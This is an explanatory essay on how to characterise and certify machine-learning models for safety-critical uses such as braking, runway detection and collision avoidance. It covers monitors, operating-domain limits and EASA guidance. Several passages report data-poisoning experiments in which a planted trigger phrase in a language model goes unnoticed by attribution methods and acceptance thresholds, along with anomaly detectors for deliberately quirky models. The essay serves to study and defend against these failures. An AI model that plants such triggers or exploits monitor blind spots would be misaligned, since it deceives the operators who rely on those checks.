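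The paper also lists certified robustness among the prediction-side guarantees. This seems wrong by the paper's own definition, because a tolerance also covers nearby inputs that never occur in the certification data. At the clear, dry reading (1, 0), if a change is measured by the larger of the changes in the two signals, A's tolerance is 0.5 and D's is only about 0.17, because lowering x by 1/6 and raising v by 1/6 brings D's score down to 0.5. A verifier can therefore distinguish the two models. Randomised smoothing also uses inputs outside the certification data, since it adds noise to every signal, including v.

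Certified robustness can still miss a dormant channel if the certified region is too small or holds the channel at zero. Consider a model that ignores light rain:

E(x, v) = relu(x) − 4·relu(v − 0.5)

In full rain, E scores −1, like D. But its tolerance at (1, 0) is 0.5, the same as A's. A verifier would find the failure only if someone set it to check every v from 0 to 1.

E's gradient with respect to v is also zero in dry weather, so a sensitivity profile computed from dry inputs would not show the defect either. The theorem's proof avoids this problem by using a linear score and a reference distribution in which every input varies. But anyone who has rainy reference inputs can run the model on them directly.

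An experiment in the same paper demonstrated this problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Shakhovska and colleagues trained it to predict which Telegram messages readers would forward heavily, and planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages from one class. When a fifth of that class's training messages contained the planted phrase, adding it to new messages from the other class made the model misclassify 99 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent when the phrase had not been planted. Coverage on clean messages hardly changed. Integrated Gradients also did not reveal the problem on clean messages, because they did not contain the phrase.

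A rain sensor is easy to test because it is a single, named input. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, too many to try. Access to internals could be most valuable in such cases, if the person examining them knows what to look for.

### Which sensitivities matter

Fidelity requires a reference model that somebody already trusts. If we chose D as the reference, A would be the model with a fidelity of 0.45. The profile also ignores the direction of each effect. Suppose v were an emergency-stop button that nobody pressed during testing. We would want a model such as relu(x) + 2v, which brakes when somebody presses the button. It has the same profile as D, so it would get the same low fidelity, although it is the safest of the three. An engineer needs a specification for an input to judge the model's sensitivity to it, and with that specification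 she can also test the input or use a verifier.

The choice of threshold also matters. In a second poisoning experiment, on a simple linear classifier of Telegram messages, the planted cue raised the share of ordinary messages misclassified as heavily forwarded from 28 to 88 per cent. Accuracy on data that contained the cue rose from 73 to 89 per cent, and coverage stayed near 90 per cent. The profile's distance from the reference (1 minus fidelity) rose from 0.098 to 0.177, a useful warning that the other measures did not provide. But the paper's acceptance limit is 0.20, so the most heavily poisoned model would still have passed.

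That limit is part of the *competence envelope*, the region of operating conditions in which both the predictions and the explanations are acceptable. With C(ω) for coverage and F(ω) for fidelity under conditions ω, the envelope is

K = { ω : C(ω) ≥ 1 − α and F(ω) ≥ 1 − β }

In the experiments, coverage had to be at least 0.88 and fidelity at least 0.80. The conditions include distribution shift, scarce training data, tampering and reduced computing resources. If coverage and fidelity only get worse as a stress increases, the envelope ends where either one first falls below its minimum. It is therefore stricter than a failure envelope, which depends only on the outputs.

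Shakhovska and colleagues trained classifiers on 300 to 4,000 messages from January, then checked their coverage and fidelity on messages from January to May. Of the 25 combinations of training size and month, 13 passed on coverage, 10 on fidelity and only 4 on both. Coverage fell in later months, and fidelity fell with less training data. The researchers take this as evidence that both checks are necessary.

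The evidence is weaker than it looks. Fidelity was identical in every month because it depends on the classifier's weights, which do not change after training. Low fidelity at small training sizes means only that the weights differ from those of a model with more data. That problem was also visible in accuracy, which in January was 72 per cent with 300 training messages and 87 per cent with 4,000.

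### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

An account of a model's internals can support much stronger claims if it explains how the parts work together. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an account to prove how accurate a model is over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

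The researchers examined the weights and found that each model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50, it gets more than 99 per cent of the attention when the others are all 45, but only about 53 per cent when they are all 49.

The most direct way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs. Another proof takes less computation because it uses the model's structure to show that the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. The proofs that take the least computation bound parts of the calculation separately and assume that the parts combine in the worst possible way, so even the simpler inputs don't have to be checked one by one.

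| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third takes 16 times less than the second but loses another 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lost points come from the simplifications in the proof. Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models that matched the simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

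The main obstacle is the small part of each calculation that the account leaves unexplained. These unexplained parts mostly cancel out in the real model, but unless a proof shows that they do, it has to allow for the worst case at every step. With one crude way of bounding them, the proved accuracy fell to 0.0003 per cent. The problem already arises in a model with one layer, and errors could compound further in a language model with dozens of layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour.

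### Estimating rare outputs from activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried such estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs, then gave each estimation method the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

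Their main method based on internals, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the output step.
2. Split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target token.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
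4. Calculate the share of these that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. Suppose the parts (a, b) are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) equally often, and the target appears when a + b is at least 4. The parts are uncorrelated, and the target never appears. But QLD would pair a = 2 with b = 2 in one of every 16 combinations, and so estimate a probability of about 6 per cent.

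QLD did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton point out that such a search can fail completely. If a model computed SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, nobody could find an input for a chosen output, but that output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A well-hidden trigger might defeat a search in the same way. They suggest estimating failure probabilities over a distribution wide enough to give every input that could occur in use at least a tiny probability, so that a dormant channel would be rare instead of absent.

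The most direct follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), used the same small models. Parulekar and Liu applied a form of subset simulation to activations, fitting a distribution to them and moving in stages towards those that produce the target. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without that adjustment and found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. The new method was the least biased, but its errors varied more from token to token than QLD's.

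Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. QLD did better than the new method on this measure because it tends to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, their method won on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the other. Some of the new method's worst underestimates occurred because the fitted distribution did not match the extremes of the real activations. A sample contains little information about those extremes, so the estimate depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to check.

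Other researchers are trying to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that calculates average outputs from the weights, using much less computation than sampling. The method works on simple, untrained layered networks with random weights, so it does not yet handle the structure that a model learns in training. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton also worked. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, describes the centre's conjecture that a method based on a model's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling. The centre has also launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

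### Detecting an unusual computation

People have to specify a failure before they can estimate its probability. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* avoids this requirement by comparing the model's internals on a new input with its internals on trusted inputs and flagging large differences.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested an early detector on models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt mentioned "Bob" but not when it mentioned "Alice". At each layer, a small classifier estimated from the activations whether a statement was true. The detector collected these readings in a vector x and calculated its distance from the readings on easy questions that mentioned Alice:

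distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average of the trusted readings and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose the readings from two layers have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The readings (1, 1) are at a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) are at a distance of about 4.5. No single reading is unusual, but these two layers normally agree.

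Results since then have been mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors built from many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the technique may already help when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes replacing distances with influence functions, to measure whether a new output depends on the same parameters as the trusted examples.

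Such a detector might flag model D's computation the first time it rained, even if nobody had thought about the rain sensor. It might also raise a false alarm the first time someone pressed an emergency-stop button, because an unusual computation can still produce the right output. It can only flag an input once it arrives, so it cannot establish in advance that D fails in rain. For a single sensor, checking for values outside the tested range would work just as well. Internals are more useful when each part of an input is ordinary and only the combination is new, as with a trigger phrase made of common words.

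## Setting operating conditions and noticing when they are left

An operator can use measurements of where a model fails once somebody turns them into a rule for when the system may run. The rule has to list the relevant conditions, their permitted values and what the system does when a condition falls outside them. The operator also needs a way to detect when this happens, and the detectors make mistakes too.

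### Writing the limits down

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, adapt a table format from automated driving for use in aircraft. Each row names a condition, gives its values and marks it "include" or "exclude". The system must not run, or must switch off, under an excluded condition. Their example is a neural-network system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. Its table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and horizontal airspeeds from 0 to 600 knots, and excludes all adverse weather. For the networks themselves, the format adds columns for the expected distribution of each quantity and the sensor that measures it.

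A table also needs a rule for conditions that nobody listed. Werner and colleagues assume that these have no effect, and require developers to check that assumption. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the OpenODD standard allows either a restrictive definition, which excludes everything unlisted, or a permissive one, which includes it. Under a permissive definition, a dirty lens would count as an approved condition if the team forgot to list it.

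Another weakness of separate rows is that they allow every combination of the included values. Taken literally, the collision-avoidance table includes an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with no forward speed. Including that combination is harmless because no aeroplane flies like that, but other combinations do occur and can be dangerous.

### A camera with three conditions

Suppose a car runs braking model A on a camera signal, and each level of fog, lens dirt or darkness lowers the signal by 0.1. With the same sensor noise as in the earlier sweep, the model meets the same required failure rate as long as the three levels add up to no more than about 3.45.

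An engineer who varies one condition at a time, with the other two at zero, will approve levels 0 to 3 of each. Those ranges allow 64 combinations, but only the 20 whose levels add up to 3 or less meet the required failure rate.

| Rule | Combinations allowed | Allowed but unsafe | Safe but not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition from 0 to 3 | 64 | 44 | 0 |
| Each condition from 0 to 1 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
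| Levels add up to at most 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Levels add up to at most 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With all three conditions at level 3, the signal is 0.1 and the car practically never brakes. Narrowing the range for each condition would prevent this but also exclude most of the safe combinations, so the table of conditions needs an extra row that excludes combinations whose total is above the limit. The problem grows with the number of conditions. If the levels vary continuously, the safe region fills half of the space allowed by separate ranges when there are two conditions, a sixth when there are three and 1/720 when there are six.

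The last rule adds a margin. Suppose the car's estimate of the total can be wrong by half a level, and fog can thicken by another half level while the car comes to a stop. Subtracting both from 3.45 leaves 2.45, so the limit in whole levels is 2. This margin excludes half of the safe combinations.

The engineer also has to check that the data cover the region. By the zero-failure rule, each of the ten remaining combinations needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even a large test set can have gaps, because it may include every level of every condition but no run that combines fog and dirt. Carmakers often use classification trees to divide each condition into classes and build test cases from them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that real operating domains are too complex for such trees and need more general descriptions.

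Training data need the same check. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their operational design domain (ODD) set ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset fell within those ranges, and the researchers discarded the rest.

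Finally, the rule must specify what the system does when conditions fall outside its limits. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) write in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* that an automated car should refuse to engage outside its ODD, and should promptly begin a safe fallback if conditions move outside it during a trip. One such fallback is to pull over and stop.

### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

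In the braking example a single sum describes how the conditions interact, but for a real system nobody may know the formula. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the boundary from records of past operation. Each recorded state i gets a score aᵢ(x), which is 1 at that state and fades towards 0 with distance. The combined score of a new state x is

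α(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

Two nearby records with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.8. A state counts as inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. Because the score falls gradually, a system can also warn its operator before the state leaves the ODD.

A common alternative is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record. To compare it with their own method, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from a set of aircraft-encounter data and tested points from it. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7 per cent of these points, while their method included 4.2 per cent. When they gave their method examples from the removed region, it wrongly included 0.55 per cent.

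Such a boundary shows where data exist, not where the model works. If a fleet has often driven in thick fog, thick fog falls inside the boundary even if the model fails there. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their method as one piece of evidence among several. Engineers still need measured failure rates to decide which of the recorded conditions to approve.

### Distribution shift and underspecification

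A model that works throughout its test data may still fail in use because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build or test it and the data it meets later. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists three causes: the training data may cover part of the operational design domain (ODD) poorly, they may come from a simulator that differs from reality, or the frequency of each case may change. For example, a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital that treats many veterans or rural patients, because cases that were rare in training are common there.

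Distribution shift can also affect two models differently even if they had the same training data and test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace this to *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

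Suppose a braking model's score is w·c + (1 − w)·r, where c is a camera signal and r is a radar signal. If the two signals are always equal in the training and test data, every w from 0 to 1 gives the same outputs, and the random starting point of training may determine w. In fog, the camera signal drops to 0.3 while the radar signal stays at 1. A model with w = 0.2 scores 0.86 and brakes, but one with w = 0.9 scores 0.37 and does not.

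D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They changed only arbitrary choices that left the ordinary test score the same, such as the random seed, and then ran *stress tests*. These included comparing subgroups, shifting the test data in a chosen way and modifying individual inputs. In every application, models with equivalent test scores behaved differently on these tests. Misleading training data alone would not explain the differences, because it should have given all the models the same defect.

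Braking models A and D, which behaved differently only in rain, are an extreme case. A failure envelope therefore applies to only one trained model. If a supplier retrains the model with the same code and data and gets the same test score, engineers still have to measure the envelope again. D'Amour and colleagues also found that constraining a model to behave as the application requires need not lower its ordinary test score.

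### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Fixed limits help only if the system can tell when it has crossed them. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor:

- An *ODD monitor* checks the stated conditions, usually with simple rules and separate sensors such as satellite positioning.
- An *out-of-distribution monitor* scores how unlike the training data an input is.
- A *model-scope monitor* looks for signs of an error in the model's internals or outputs.

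Checking an input against the stated operating conditions is different from checking whether it resembles anything in the training data, since an input can pass the first check and fail the second. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* makes the surrounding system responsible for keeping inputs that fail either check away from the model.

For the runway detector, the out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The model-scope monitor recorded the values that reached the last layer when the network made correct detections, drew boxes around those values, and rejected images whose values fell outside every box.

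### Conformal prediction

Any such score needs a threshold, and *conformal prediction* is a way to set one with a guarantee. The engineer keeps back n inputs that played no part in building the score. For a permitted false-alarm rate ε, she sorts their scores and sets the threshold t at the k-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

A new input then scores above t with probability at most ε. For example, with n = 999 and ε = 0.01, k is 990, so the new input scores above t only if its score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. If its score is equally likely to have any rank, this happens with probability at most 1 per cent.

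The guarantee needs no assumption about the model or the shape of the data's distribution, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the new input comes from a foggy morning and the other 999 come from clear days. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not limit the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses.

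Christensen and colleagues used this method to set their boundary's threshold so that it would exclude at most 10 per cent of states like the recorded ones. In tests on artificial states, the boundary wrongly excluded 41 per cent of those inside the ODD of a vertical collision-avoidance system and 54 per cent of those inside the ODD of a horizontal one. These rates are consistent with the guarantee because the researchers generated the test states differently, and many lay in parts of the ODD that the recorded flights never visited.

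Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible labels instead of an alarm. For a chosen coverage of 95 per cent, the set contains the correct label at least 95 per cent of the time, again under exchangeability. A system could then *abstain*, or decline to answer, whenever the set contains more than one label. But the 95 per cent is an average over all inputs. Suppose half the sets contain two labels and always include the correct one, while the other half contain one label. All the errors then fall in the single-label sets, so up to 10 per cent of the answers the system gives are wrong.

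### Missed exits and false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more exits from the approved conditions but also causes more false alarms. Because exits are usually rare, even a good monitor can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a system is outside its approved conditions for 1 minute in 1,000, and its monitor detects 99 per cent of those minutes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

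Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 simulated images of runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The first three columns of figures are shares of all the images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors in use | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
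|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors removed nearly half of the wrong results, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have achieved 8.2 of the 9.7 percentage points by which wrong results fell. The network is still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images the monitors accept. The out-of-distribution monitor adds nothing to the other two by this measure. These were deliberately simple monitors on a small network, and Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

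Whether an alarm is false also depends on the monitor's purpose. When the researchers added heavy fog to the images, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95 per cent of them, although the network was right on 71 per cent. As predictions of errors, most of those alarms were false. But the ODD excluded fog, so they were correct as warnings that the aircraft had left its approved conditions. The ODD monitor would have missed the fog because it checked only position and attitude.

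Ünal and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, could recognise operating conditions without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, such as types of road marking, surface damage and weather. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, recognised 73 and 72 per cent of them, though GPT-4o's result ranged from 22 to 73 per cent depending on the prompt. The researchers judged these rates too low for a car to rely on alone, because an undetected condition could let the system engage when it shouldn't. They considered the models good enough for checking routes in advance with human oversight. More recent models may do better.

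On a second dataset of street scenes, with fewer and more common kinds of object, Gemini missed fewer objects than GPT-4o but reported more that were not there. For every 1,000 objects present, the published rates imply 23 misses and about 400 false reports for Gemini, compared with 78 misses and about 200 false reports for GPT-4o. Ünal and colleagues preferred GPT-4o's balance because a false report can trigger an unnecessary fallback, which is itself dangerous in dense traffic.

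### When the detector is also a learned model

The National Academies explain why it is hard to eliminate errors in detecting when a system has left its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is approved for. A car approved only for motorways, in daylight and good weather, can check its position by satellite, but it needs a camera and a learned model to recognise fog or rain. Poor light and bad weather degrade the camera's images, so the detector may be least reliable in the conditions it has to detect. To train it, designers collect examples of all the ways the car could leave its ODD. The detector's measured error rate holds only if those examples represent the departures that will happen in use, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment.

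Detecting new kinds of object raises a further problem. A novelty detector usually compares a network's internal values for a new object with its values for known ones, but networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires. Let h(x) be the internal values for input x, and suppose the network learned to ignore changes in some direction u. Then

h(x + t·u) = h(x), for every t

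and any score based on h stays the same however far the input moves in that direction. For example, a network that tells cars from pedestrians by shape alone could have the same internal values for a burning car as for any other car. The National Academies note that researchers try to avoid this by training on data that are as varied as possible, but no dataset is certain to contain every direction that will matter.

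A monitor that uses a few chosen measurements can have the same blind spot. Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution monitor rejected 99.8 per cent of images with even slight random noise. When they applied a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate rose from 20.2 to 38.6 per cent, but the monitor rejected 19.4 per cent of the blurred images, compared with 19.1 per cent of the originals. The blur evidently changed the images in ways that barely affected the four properties the monitor measures.

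### Handing over to a backup

After a monitor rejects an input, something else has to control the machine. This is usually a backup controller simple enough for engineers to analyse fully, such as one that brakes gently in a straight line. It has to work from whatever state the machine is in at the handover, and it should not depend on the sensor that has just become unreliable.

Time is often the tightest constraint. Suppose fog reduces a camera's view to 50 metres, an obstacle is at the limit of visibility, and the backup brakes as hard as the car in the earlier stopping-distance example. The monitor has half a second to react at 20 metres per second, but four seconds at 10 metres per second. A system can therefore respond to uncertainty by slowing down before it hands over control. The National Academies recommend this kind of hedging. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100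 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can see better.

In aircraft collision avoidance, the correct advisories already exist in a table that is too large for certified aircraft computers. Werner and colleagues describe Safety Net, which combines neural networks with sparse lookup tables to reproduce the original table exactly. This removes the network's errors, but it requires a table of the right answer for every input, and no such table exists for camera images.

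### Why a monitor still needs fixed limits

A monitor can respond to the fog on the road today, and sometimes to a problem nobody listed, which a written limit cannot do. But it responds only once the input has arrived. A haulage company deciding whether to buy automated trucks for a foggy port needs to know beforehand how much of the year the trucks could run, which depends on the failure envelope and the local weather.

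The benefit of a monitor also depends on how well the fixed limits keep the system out of trouble. Suppose a car spends 1 per cent of its time outside its ODD, its model fails half the time there, and its monitor misses 27 per cent of exits, as the best vision-language model missed 27 per cent of the conditions in Ünal and colleagues' test. The rate of undetected failures is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.00135

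or 0.135 per cent. Without the monitor it would be 0.5 per cent, so the monitor helps considerably, but the result still exceeds a limit of 0.1 per cent. If the operator chooses routes that keep the car inside its ODD for all but 0.1 per cent of the time, the rate falls to 0.0135 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the model's failures, which is doubtful if both use the same camera. In the worst case, the monitor misses exactly the exits on which the model fails, and the rate of undetected failures on the original routes would be 0.27 per cent, twice the first estimate. Engineers have to measure how often the two fail together across the range of conditions before they can rely on the monitor. Those tests are part of characterising the system in advance.

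## What certification and accident investigation ask for

An aviation authority decides whether a new type of aircraft may carry passengers before it has carried any. The authority can examine only the design and the test results, but its decision covers every later flight, including those in conditions that no test reproduced. An accident investigator starts with one flight that went wrong and needs to find out why, and what would prevent it from happening again.

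*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists regulators and accident investigators separately among the people who want explanations of learned models, and sorts explanations by whether they come before, during or after a prediction. A regulator can ask why a model gave a particular output in a test, but the answer doesn't show what the model does in other conditions. To approve the model, the regulator also needs claims that cover whole ranges of conditions.

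*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers of critical systems such as flight controls support claims of this kind. They describe the environment, list the hazards, write safety requirements for each hazard, and check that the requirements are sufficient. They specify the system, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. They must then show, with a *safety case* (a structured argument supported by evidence), that this work makes the system safe enough for a stated use.

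Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, and they trace the failures to the requirements instead. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, crashed twice after its designers failed to address the hazard of a fault in a single airflow sensor. Learned models make requirements harder to write, because engineers struggle to specify tasks such as recognising pedestrians. They also make verification harder, because it normally relies on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour.

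### What EASA expects

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its expectations for learned models in a series of concept papers. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). EASA can refer to this non-binding guidance in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

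The guidance treats learning assurance and explainability as separate kinds of evidence. *Learning assurance* means the planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust. *Explainability* is the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

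Learning assurance mostly involves characterising a model in advance. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the objectives require applicants to provide numerical bounds on how well the model generalises, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it is stable throughout its operational design domain (ODD), including in unusual cases. The paper concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet these objectives.

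EASA also asks for evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the space of conditions into boxes and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each. Every added quantity multiplies the number of boxes, so the method suits a collision-avoidance network with five inputs far better than a camera system.

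EASA divides explainability by audience. *Operational explainability* is for the end user, such as a pilot who has a few seconds to decide whether to follow an advisory. *Development and post-operation explainability* is for engineers, certification staff and investigators, who have more time and need more detail. The system must also record the data they need to explain its behaviour later. An explanation that satisfies a pilot may be useless to an investigator, and vice versa.

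EASA says one purpose of explanations during development is to help find the model's boundaries, which they can do by suggesting tests. If an explanation of a runway detector's output highlights a painted number, engineers can remove or blur the number and measure how often the detector fails. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients can assign identical scores to models with very different tolerances, so their scores alone can't establish a boundary. EASA's guidance requires separate evidence of robustness as part of learning assurance.

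EASA also uses "explainability" more broadly than most research on the subject does. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A list of conditions in which a runway detector is unreliable would count, although it doesn't explain any particular output. An applicant who offered only heat maps would leave out much of what EASA means by the term.

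### The most critical functions

Aviation assigns each function a development assurance level (DAL) according to the harm its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). In its 2024 guidance, EASA did not expect to accept learned components at levels A or B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management, until it had more experience with them.

This limit makes sense because no practical test can run long enough to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, and verifiers can't yet show this for large perception networks. Explaining every output in a test would not increase the amount of testing.

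Researchers are nevertheless working on the highest level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the United States' Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), applies a method called Overarching Properties, which replaces a fixed list of development activities with three properties that an applicant has to demonstrate:

- *Intent*: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
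- *Correctness*: the system implements that behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the system that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is particularly hard to show for learned models. Braking model D, which worked in dry weather but failed in rain, had a weight on its rain sensor that the braking task didn't need. An applicant would have to show that this weight is harmless, which it isn't. Engineers can often trace each line of conventional code to a requirement and remove any line they can't trace, but nobody can do this for millions of learned parameters. The FAA report acknowledges that the approach needs further work.

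### Rules still in preparation

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They respond to the European Union's AI Act and set general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

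The proposal grades systems by how much authority they have and how much their failure could affect safety. EASA told the training publication Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it would initially limit how critical a learned system may be and would not permit safety-related systems to keep learning during operation. A model that kept learning in service could drift from the one the authority approved, and the original evidence would then no longer apply. Developers may still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

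For the period after approval, the same proposal would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records that investigators can use. EASA therefore wants evidence of the system's limits before approval and the means to explain its behaviour afterwards.

A second proposal will apply these general requirements to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but in September AVweb still described it as forthcoming. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present (Level 3). Comments closed on 12 August.

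The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a companion standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, on how to develop and assure aviation equipment that contains machine learning. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting material on use cases and reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Until the standard and EASA's rules are final, applicants have to agree on much of the evidence with the authority case by case.

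### Road vehicles and medical devices

Countries differ in how much they require before a car is used. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek recalls once the vehicles are on the road. Many other countries require approval first, often under United Nations regulations.

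UN Regulation No. 157, for example, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without constant supervision. At up to 60 kilometres per hour, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. Because this requirement covers a range of speeds, a manufacturer has to establish in advance that the car meets it. The regulation also requires a recorder that stores events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres. After a crash, the recorder helps investigators determine whether the system or the driver was in control, although it does not help the car avoid that crash.

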